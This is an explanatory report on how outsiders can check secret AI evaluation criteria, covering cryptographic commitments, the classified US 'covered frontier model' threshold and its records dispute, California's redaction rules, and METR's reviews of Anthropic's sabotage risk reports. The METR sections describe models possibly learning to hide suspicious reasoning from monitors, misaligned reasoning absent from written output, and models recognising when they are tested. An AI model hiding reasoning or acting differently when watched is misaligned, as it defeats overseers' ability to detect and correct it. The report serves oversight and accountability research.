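# Verifying adherence to secret AI criteria: cryptographic commitments, secure enclaves and delayed disclosure

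## What a secret criterion is and what outsiders would need to check

A secret criterion is a rule, threshold or test that decides how a government, company or evaluator treats an AI model, and that is wholly or partly hidden from the public. The holder is the body that sets the criterion and keeps it secret. Governments already use such criteria. Under a US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" through a classified process. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), a state body that tests advanced models and is now called the AI Security Institute, keeps the details of its methods confidential. Outsiders have to rely on a verdict without seeing the rule behind it. Cryptographers, lawyers and regulators have found several ways to give outsiders more evidence to go on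 while the rule stays hidden, some of them older than modern AI.

Suppose an agency tests new AI models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The test has 100 tasks, and under the agency's internal rule any model that completes 40 or more is too dangerous for general release. A developer submits a model, which completes 31. The agency announces that the model "fell below the danger threshold", and the developer puts it on sale. The agency will not disclose the tasks, the score or the threshold. A hospital's head of security who wants to know whether to worry about the model has only the agency's announcement to go on.

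### Why the agency would keep quiet

One reason for secrecy is that people who know a criterion can game it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law review article on automated decisions by governments and firms, gives the example of the US tax authority, which looks for signs in tax returns that correlate with evasion. If the public knew the signs, evaders would change what they write and the signs would stop predicting anything. In the invented case, a developer with a copy of the 100 tasks could train its model to fail those tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. The AI Safety Institute gives this reason for its confidentiality: "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". Publication harms some measures more than others, though, because, as Kroll and colleagues note, people game weak proxies that are easy to alter more than they game features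 close to the thing being measured. By that reasoning, publication would do more harm to a written quiz about hacking than to a test in which the model has to break into a working network.

Publication could also help attackers, even without the answers, because the questions alone can reveal a good deal. The tasks describe attacks that work or nearly work, and a list of what a government fears most is useful to anyone planning an attack.

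A task may also be secret because it draws on classified sources. It might copy a software weakness that an intelligence service learned about from an informer, and publishing the task would expose the informer. Some US testing does take place in classified environments. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, wrote in May that its agreements with AI developers support such testing.

The last common reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. A lender guards its formula for granting credit, and Kroll and colleagues consider that a legitimate interest. In the invented case, the secrets might belong to the developer or to a contractor who wrote the tasks. According to NIST, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards for national-security testing, and a company has obvious reasons not to want the results made public.

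These are decent reasons, and they all apply to the tasks, but they cover the rest of the secret less well. The case for hiding the number 40 is weaker as long as the tasks stay hidden, because a developer who has never seen the tasks cannot easily aim for 39. None of the reasons seems to justify hiding when the agency wrote its rule or how many rules it had on file, and the agency could disclose those facts and lose little. Courts routinely work from partial information, doing without classified documents, sealed juvenile records and hearsay. Kroll and colleagues take the rules of evidence as precedent for the view that "optimal oversight does not require full information".

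### The four questions

An outsider who wanted to rely on the word "below" would need answers to four questions.

1. Did the holder fix the criterion before seeing the result?
2. Did the holder apply it as written?
3. Was it the only criterion in force?
4. Is it a good criterion?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Suppose a less honest agency has set the cut-off at 40 and the model scores 46. The developer complains, and that afternoon the agency raises the cut-off to 50, leaving the public announcement unchanged. The timing may be the only problem. The testers may apply the new cut-off faithfully, there may be no other cut-off, and 50 may be the better number.

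Now suppose the agency set the threshold at 40 in January and never changed it. Its procedure gives the model ten attempts at each task, but a hurried tester gives it only one, and a model that would have scored 46 scores 31. Proof that the threshold dates from January would not reveal that the tester departed from the procedure.

The agency could also have written down three cut-offs in January (40, 50 and 60) and sealed each in its own dated envelope. After the test, it opens only the envelope with the cut-off that gives the result it wants. Outsiders can confirm that this cut-off predates the test and that the testers followed it, but they don't know that the other two envelopes exist. This is called selective opening, and no check that examines one envelope at a time can detect it.

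Finally, the agency may do everything properly, with one rule, an honest date and ten attempts at every task, and 40 may still be too high, because a model that completes 20 of the tasks can already shut down a hospital. It could also happen that a committee of the country's best experts picks the right number but the testers skip half the tasks.

Kroll and colleagues have a name for much of what the first three questions ask about, "procedural regularity". It has four parts:

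- The decision-maker uses the same rule for every decision.
- It specifies the rule in full, and records it reliably, before it knows whom the rule will affect.
- A reviewer with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- If the decision needs random inputs, no interested party controls them.

That covers the timing and application of a rule well, but hidden alternatives only in part. An agency that used 40 for one developer and 60 for another would fail the requirement of a single rule, but an agency with three envelopes and only one model to judge could pass. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee that a practice is good policy, and they treat the practice's justification as a separate problem.

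Randomness matters for AI models because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a score is partly luck. An agency might follow its test instructions in four runs, get 43, 41, 42 and 38, and report only the 38. A written criterion therefore has to state the number of runs and which of them counts. Kroll and colleagues warn of the same problem in lotteries, where an operator can repeat a random process until it likes the outcome, and a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. They propose deriving every random choice from one recorded starting value, a seed, which comes from a source outside the operator's control. A reviewer can then replay the whole process.

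Applying a rule "as written" also requires precise wording. Kroll and colleagues point out that legislators often leave rules vague on purpose, because they cannot agree on the details, cannot foresee the cases, or want to find out what works. If the agency's rule were that a model must not give "meaningful help to a skilled attacker", a copy sealed in January would settle very little, because the decision would depend on how an official applied those words to a test result in June. For such rules, an outsider needs to know who interpreted them and on what record. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise computer scientists to build systems that someone can review afterwards, instead of aiming only at conformity with a specification.

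The agency would solve only part of the problem by publishing everything. A hospital that knew the threshold was 40 still could not tell whether the testers had used 40. Kroll and colleagues imagine a traveller pulled aside for a search at an airport, who may have read the published rule and still wonder whether they were selected under the rule or on an official's whim.

### Structured transparency

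If full publication is both unwelcome and insufficient, the useful question is which facts should reach whom. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for answering it, and *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies that framework to audits of AI models. Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that a party learns only the answer it is entitled to. The designer has to decide who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. In the invented case, the public might be entitled to the verdict and to proof that the agency fixed one rule in advance and followed it, but it would not be entitled to see the tasks.

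The first of three obstacles is the copy problem. Anyone who receives information controls it from then on. If the agency shows its tasks to the developer, or to a legislator's assistant, it cannot take them back and has no technical means of preventing further copies. Trask and colleagues regard this problem as unsolvable. A designer can instead avoid handing over a copy in the first place.

The bundling problem arises when revealing a fact someone needs also reveals facts they should not have. A common example is a barman who checks a driving licence to confirm that a customer is of age and also learns the customer's address. The agency has the same problem with its January memorandum. To prove the date, it would have to show the document, which also contains the cut-off and the tasks.

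Appointing an inspector to read everything and report back creates the recursive oversight problem. The inspector would know as much as the agency does and could leak that information, sell it or go easy on old colleagues, so someone else would have to oversee the inspector and would also need access.

Both papers also describe the edit problem, the obstacle most relevant to a secret threshold. If the body that stores information alters it before passing it on, the recipient cannot tell. For example, if the agency prints a memorandum in June with a January date on it, outsiders cannot tell whether the text was written in January.

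The framework addresses these problems with five components. Input privacy, one of the five, means that someone can process information without being able to read it. The agency would run its tasks on the model without seeing the developer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the developer would never see the tasks. Bluemke and colleagues compare input privacy to the envelope around a letter.

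Output privacy concerns what a recipient can work out from the answer. In the letter analogy, it corresponds to leaving the sensitive parts out of the letter. Even the word "below" leaks information if a developer can ask for a verdict repeatedly. A developer able to tune its model to any score could submit a version that scores 50, then one that scores 25 or 75 depending on the verdict, and keep halving the range. It would need at most seven verdicts to find a cut-off anywhere from 1 to 100. *Security without Dystopia*, by Eric Drexler, one of the framework's originators, lists a limited "query budget" as a remedy. Drexler has mass surveillance in mind there, but a cap on the number of verdicts per developer would limit leaks in the same way.

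Input verification, like the signature on a letter, lets a recipient check where information came from, or some attribute of it such as its date. In the invented case, outsiders would want to check that the model tested was the one that later went on sale, and that the cut-off was the one the agency's director approved in January. Trask and colleagues thought the technical tools for this were perhaps the most promising of the set, and the least used.

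Output verification checks the processing itself. In this case, it would check whether the score of 31 came from all 100 tasks, at ten attempts each, and whether the testers compared it with 40. With paper records, a verifier has to look at everything to establish this, as a tax auditor does with a company's books. With input privacy in place, an auditor could learn the result of one targeted check and see nothing else. The framework addresses recursive oversight in this way, since an inspector who never holds the secrets cannot leak them.

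Flow governance determines who may change the arrangement. Bluemke and colleagues mention safe-deposit boxes that need several keys. With a similar arrangement, the agency might be unable to raise its cut-off from 40 to 50, or to open the file to anyone, unless a judge and an independent inspector each used a key. Arms control offers a working precedent for flows with agreed limits. Drexler recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile sites under rules on how often they could visit and what kind of access they had.

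Not every flow needs all five components. Trask and colleagues would omit both kinds of verification for household smart meters because, they argue, nobody gains from feeding in false readings. A secret danger threshold has to rely mainly on verification, because the developer wants to sell, the agency may want to please the developer or avoid admitting a mistake, and a convenient verdict suits them both. Credit scoring, another of their examples, is closer to this case. Lenders often have no duty to reveal their formulas, because of concerns about gaming and intellectual property. Trask and colleagues suggest that output verification could let outside auditors test a formula for fairness while it stays private.

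Four tools recur in proposals for checking secret criteria. A commitment is a short published value that lets anyone check, when the holder releases a hidden text, that the text has not changed since the commitment was made. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true, for example that a hidden score is below a hidden cut-off, without revealing anything else. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated computing environment in which the developer's model could run on the agency's tasks without the agency seeing the model or the developer seeing the tasks. A release trigger is the date or event at which the holder must publish the secret material or review it for publication.

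None of this shows that 40 is the right cut-off. Trask and colleagues call their own tools "morally agnostic". In their example, every component works, but a company trains an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption and then uses what it learns to manipulate them. Proofs about hidden rules can help a little in assessing the rules' quality. Kroll and colleagues describe a proof that a credit score would have been the same with the applicant's gender reversed, and an agency could similarly prove that its cut-off is below 50. But somebody has to read the tasks to judge whether a cut-off below 50 is safe.

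## The classified US threshold for "covered frontier models"

The closest real counterpart to the invented agency's cut-off of 40 is the threshold at which the US government designates an AI model a "covered frontier model". In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to set this threshold. It concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities". The government asks developers of models that reach the threshold to give it access before they release the models to outside partners.

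### What the order makes secret

Section 3(a) of the order, printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" and to determine the threshold. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

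The wording leaves it unclear which decision belongs to the director. The threshold is the only thing section 3(a) tells anyone to "determine", so read literally, the director sets the number and someone else may apply it. A policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* gives the director the final decision on whether each model is covered. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, instead read the passage in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 26 June as a power to decide when to share assessments with developers. Anyone checking whether the holder applied the rule as written would have to settle this first, because a designation by the wrong official breaks the rule even if the score is right.

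Section 3(b) provides for a voluntary framework that a developer can use to find out whether a model under development counts as covered, to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", and to help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners.

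Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so a developer may decline to participate. The Congressional Research Service points out that coverage could have gaps if major developers do decline, or if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly.

The word "classified" appears only once in section 3, where it describes the benchmarking process. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that later sued for the framework, relies on the fact that the order makes the benchmark secret but not the framework. However, the order does not require anyone to publish the framework, record when the agencies fixed the threshold, give notice of a change, report to Congress, or announce which models are covered. The agencies must "maintain" the benchmark,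 so they will presumably revise it as models improve. An outsider could not tell whether a revision was overdue or made to suit a particular developer.

### The June restrictions

On 12 June, ten days after the order and seven weeks before the threshold was due, the government restricted access to two models by another route. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees inside the United States, from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the company had ninety minutes to comply. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

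Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators recounted these events in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August. The department had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding" (a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). It restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration. In its September complaint, Protect Democracy noted that nobody had disclosed who the Mythos partners were or how the agencies had chosen them.

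The episode suggests that the threshold is not the only criterion in force. A model could fall below the NSA's threshold, or never enter the voluntary framework, and still lose its users overnight under export-control law. Outsiders have not seen whatever standard the Commerce Department applied to Anthropic in June, and they cannot tell whether it existed before 12 June.

The public may also have lost a point of comparison in June. Budd's U.S. Senate letter concerned reports that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model-testing unit at NIST, to stop publishing its findings. CAISI had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as May. Budd did not object to the NSA's role and praised its expertise, but he asked that CAISI's research still be published "to the extent possible". If CAISI's scores were public, outsiders could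 at least ask why a model that did well in its tests had not been designated a covered frontier model.

### A framework shown to a few companies

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline but declined to say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official as saying, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them ...". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the text with a wider group, which included Meta and Nvidia, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

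Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in September that nobody at the meeting was allowed to scan or photograph the document, so the companies are working largely from memory. This is a simple case of the edit problem, because a company that suspects officials of changing the text since August has no copy to compare with the new version.

Outsiders know about the contents from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 4 August that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. One source summed up the definition for Axios as the government telling industry "you know what I mean".

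That test differs from the one in the order, which depends on a measured level of cyber ability. The reported framework would not cover a very capable hacking model released with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Nolan notes that the models that worry Washington most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, are open-weight releases. The agencies may apply the reported definition first and the NSA's threshold second, or officials may use the vaguer wording and treat the benchmark score as one input among several. No public document settles which. If officials decide by the vaguer wording, a sealed copy of the threshold would prove little.

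The sources also said that during the 30-day review, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and officials from several parts of the administration would take part. Employees would have limited access, which Nolan takes to include the developer's own staff. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to launch instead of early versions. This helps with one of the checks from the invented case, whether the model tested is the one that goes on sale, because a nearly finished model has less time to change. The logs could also help if they recorded test runs as well as users and if someone outside the review could read them, but it is not known whether either condition would be met.

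On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the president in a letter to release the framework. They accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it, but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needed the whole framework to legislate sensibly.

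### The records request and the reply of 30 October

By then the dispute was already in court. On 7 August Protect Democracy had filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law on access to government records, with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme, and for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities launched in July. The cyber director's office said on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on 1 September.

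Its complaint expressly leaves out the classified benchmarks and thresholds, so even a complete win would keep the threshold secret. The suit concerns the procedure around the threshold, where the case for secrecy looks weakest.

In mid-September the science office made the first release, 132 pages, almost all of them blanked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the involvement of two officials, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein. On 15 September the parties narrowed the request to four categories of record, and on 30 October the cyber director's office replied for all four defendants. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration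 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The 132 pages and the 60 pages are separate productions. The earlier one came from the science office alone, and the later one answered the narrowed request on behalf of four agencies. The October letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index as follows.

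| Records withheld | Pages | Dates in 2026 | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have a covered model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3, 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified national-security information. Exemption 3 protects information that another statute keeps confidential, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential commercial information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, presidential communications and legal advice. The government also said it could not separate out any passage for release. On 6 November, Bot Mutiny reported finding no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

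The index cites Exemption 1, which covers classified information, for the blank pages. That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's description of the framework in August as unclassified. Someone may have classified it afterwards, or some of the seven pages may quote the classified benchmark, though in that case one would expect the government to release the rest.

The entry on legal authority is also odd, because the government offered the May draft of an executive order as its record of the authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It has not publicly named a statute that grants this authority.

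A harder problem is that the earliest message is dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, yet the index describes the messages as clearing partners for access to a "covered model". Either the agencies had a working threshold well before the deadline, or they treated a model as covered before they had fixed a threshold, or whoever wrote the index used the term loosely. The index doesn't show which is true, but a judge or a congressional committee could find out by comparing the first message with the first dated version of the threshold.

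The index also allows a limited check on the framework, because it gives the document's page count and date. If the government later released nine pages dated September, readers would know it was a different document. They could not detect a rewrite that kept the seven pages and the original date. With a published cryptographic commitment, they could detect even a one-word change.

### Reasons for secrecy and objections to it

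The administration has explained its secrecy mostly by citing these exemptions. The usual reasons for secrecy apply to the benchmark, since developers could train to the test and attackers could learn from the tasks. The government justifies withholding the messages about partners by saying it drew the names from confidential customer lists that the labs had submitted. That is a fair commercial reason, and attackers could also use a list of companies holding an unreleased hacking model to choose targets. The October letter asserts that disclosing the framework "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This claim is the least convincing, because officials had already presented the text to a group of competing companies and its reported contents are mostly procedural.

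Critics worry first about favouritism. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction" in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. But he objected that the undefined criteria and the government's role in choosing partners leave the executive free to punish companies it is in conflict with. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of having already retaliated against AI companies over limits they placed on the use of their technology. Neither has shown that the agencies manipulated the covered-model threshold to help or harm any company. Because the threshold, the scores and the designations are all secret, it is hard to see how an outsider could show this, or how an honest agency could prove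 that it had applied the threshold fairly.

The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that a framework shared only with the largest companies will entrench those companies' models. Open-weight developers told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model, and some expect customers to move to closed models that look "government-approved". The framework could also help smaller developers, since companies outside it face fewer regulatory hurdles while they try to catch up. Small developers can't plan for either outcome without knowing the rules.

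Even large developers have trouble planning. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that they may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold. In their U.S. Senate letter, the five senators add that customers such as hospitals and foreign governments may choose a Chinese model if they fear losing an American one without notice. Participation may also be less voluntary than section 3(c) suggests. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". After what happened to Anthropic in June, a developer would hesitate to refuse.

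The Federation of American Scientists focuses on the NSA's double role. The agency helps write the benchmark, and on the federation's reading its director also decides which models meet it. If the testers make a mistake, no outside expert can catch it. Developers cannot verify that the agency treats their competitors the same way, and the federation expects some to decide that taking part isn't worth the trouble.

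### Proposed remedies

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres test models before the NSA rules on them. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do classified work under government contracts that restrict outside income. No developer pays them, so they have no commercial stake in a verdict. The agencies would still write the classified benchmarks. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to a centre, whose staff would test it in an isolated environment and keep the full logs and code versions. For each standard, they would report in secret that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA director would make the final decision after receiving the report. The memo's cost estimate is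 roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

This would help most with checking how the criteria are applied. If testers gave a model one attempt at each task instead of ten, the log would record it, and a director who overruled a centre would be contradicting a written record. Saved code versions would also show which edition of the benchmark the centre had used. However, the centres are less independent of the government than of the developers. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them, and they must disclose their activities fully to their sponsor. The reports would stay classified, so the public would gain nothing directly. The memo's proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which accredited assessors examine a service and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. Unlike the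 centres, FedRAMP assessors work to published standards.

The memo also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. As a warning, it cites CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the agency set up in 2021 without clear membership rules. The first members came largely from the biggest cloud and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later said it should clarify how to join. Publishing the partner criteria would pose little security risk, since they describe who may hold a dangerous model, not how to build or defeat one.

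Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep the benchmark classified but add a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review. Hardware export controls already use public measures such as processor speed. Developers can easily evade a computing limit by training just beneath it, so the screen would work best for deciding whom to test, while the secret benchmark still decided the result. The screen would also give everybody one criterion they could check.

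### What each party can check today

Congress has the strongest means of checking the threshold, because its committees can demand documents and take classified briefings. In principle they could answer all four questions by reading the dated threshold, comparing it with the test results, asking what other criteria were in use, and bringing in experts to judge the number. However, the order does not provide for a report to Congress that they could start from. In August the senators asked basic questions about which standards apply, which officials decide, under what law, and how a company can appeal. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On 1 September Protect Democracy was still alleging that Congress had not seen the rules.

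A court can do less. The judge in the FOIA case may read the withheld framework in private and rule on the exemptions. That would test whether the procedure can be kept secret, but not the threshold, which nobody in the case has requested. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government (section 5(c), Federal Register), so a developer that believed the NSA had misapplied the threshold would have to rely on other laws. Those might allow a challenge, especially to an export-control directive, but the developer would be challenging a decision whose standard it had not seen.

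A participating company can run its own cyber tests on its model, so it would probably notice a wildly wrong verdict. It has heard the framework explained and, if it was consulted, has argued over the draft, which gave it some say in how good the procedure is. It may learn its assessment if officials think that "appropriate". But it cannot establish when the agencies set the threshold or whether they applied the same one to its rivals.

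The public has the order, some press accounts, and an index entry for a seven-page document dated 31 July, which are not enough to answer any of the four questions for a particular model. In the invented case, the hospital's head of security had an announcement that the model "fell below the danger threshold". The real order does not require such an announcement, and a hospital choosing a model today may have no way of knowing whether the NSA ever tested it.

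## Redacted company safety documents and outside readers

AI companies also keep parts of their safety rules and test results secret. In some cases, the company publishes a document with passages blacked out and gives the full text to an outside reader, who tells the public whether the missing passages matter.

Public documents alone leave much unknown about whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept a set of these promises. The average score was 52% overall but 17% for promises to secure model weights, on which 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could not tell whether a company that scored zero had done nothing or had good security that it had not disclosed.

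### California's redaction rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

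The section names nobody who may demand the text during those five years, and it does not require the developer to publish it afterwards. The state attorney general enforces the law's civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025) and could presumably seek the text in an investigation or lawsuit, but that would not necessarily make it public. For example, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the attorney general's reports to the legislature on whistleblower complaints to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

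Martinez (2025) points out in a law review post that the right to redact covers only published documents. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The section gives developers no right to redact that summary, but they write it and can choose what to include.

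The retention rule would help in a later dispute because it prohibits the developer from discarding the text. But the developer may hold the only copy, and it does not have to publish a hash (a short digital fingerprint) that would expose later changes. A separate rule requires the developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. If the changed passage is redacted, readers may learn that the framework changed but not how.

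Other rules give officials the full text. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to developers' safety protocols on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires. Developers had to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, unredacted unless national-security law requires otherwise. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office can therefore check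 redactions against the full text, while California's law does not provide for such a check.

### METR's first review

Anthropic has voluntarily gone further by giving full texts to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and publishes an opinion on them. In October 2025 the company released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the report as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy.

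According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read the report both with and without redactions, a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. They also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its autonomy thresholds. Anthropic filled in a checklist of assumptions for METR, with answers that remain private. The assumptions included that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability and had not held back anything essential.

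One of Anthropic's answers to METR was wrong, or at least too confident. Claude models write out reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intent. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, a model may learn to leave it out while behaving just as badly. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models, but when METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A cryptographic commitment to the first answer would have preserved it without revealing the problem.

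METR thought the redactions were reasonable. They covered technical details of training and data filtering, differences between model generations, and the status of internal research. Anthropic said it had redacted these passages because of misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that those reasons applied. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the text was intact.

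Only two of the hidden items mattered to METR's own conclusions: an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told the public what kind of information it had shared on both points. The public was still relying on METR, which was relying largely on Anthropic. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates. It had also hoped to check the checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published.

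METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that never appeared in its written reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might miss it. METR also thought that Anthropic overstated its ability to rule out that the model had recognised it was being tested.

### The review of Opus 4.6

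Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 and gave METR the unredacted draft the next day. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the report's five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them "intellectual property protection". METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to "public safety reasons", and METR would have cited operational security as well. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, but that the public would have learned little about the risk from any of the five.

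The larger disagreements concerned the evidence. METR doubted that Anthropic's behavioural tests were sensitive enough, because models can often tell when they are being tested. It also found very little evidence that set an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic had relied mainly on a staff survey in which none of 16 participants believed that the model could, within three months and with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first answered differently, with three calling it likely and two already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. This concern bears directly on whether a holder applies its criterion as written. METR found the issue in a document that Anthropic had already published, so an outside reader's expertise can matter as much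 as their access.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private. For example, it told METR that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have put such information in the report. Readers can't tell when a company leaves information out of a report entirely, because no blacked-out passage marks the omission.

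Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's draft, and METR then published reviews of both the 11 February and the 3 March versions, with a list of the objections it had dropped. Because METR held a copy of each version, Anthropic could not have swapped one for the other without at least METR noticing, and this check required no cryptography.

### A figure close to two

The August 2026 risk report came closer to the problem of a threshold applied in private. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The threshold is public, but much of the evidence on whether a model has reached it is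 confidential.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

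Anthropic could instead have published a valid zero-knowledge proof that its central estimate was below two, but readers would still not have known how close the judgment was. METR's staff agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

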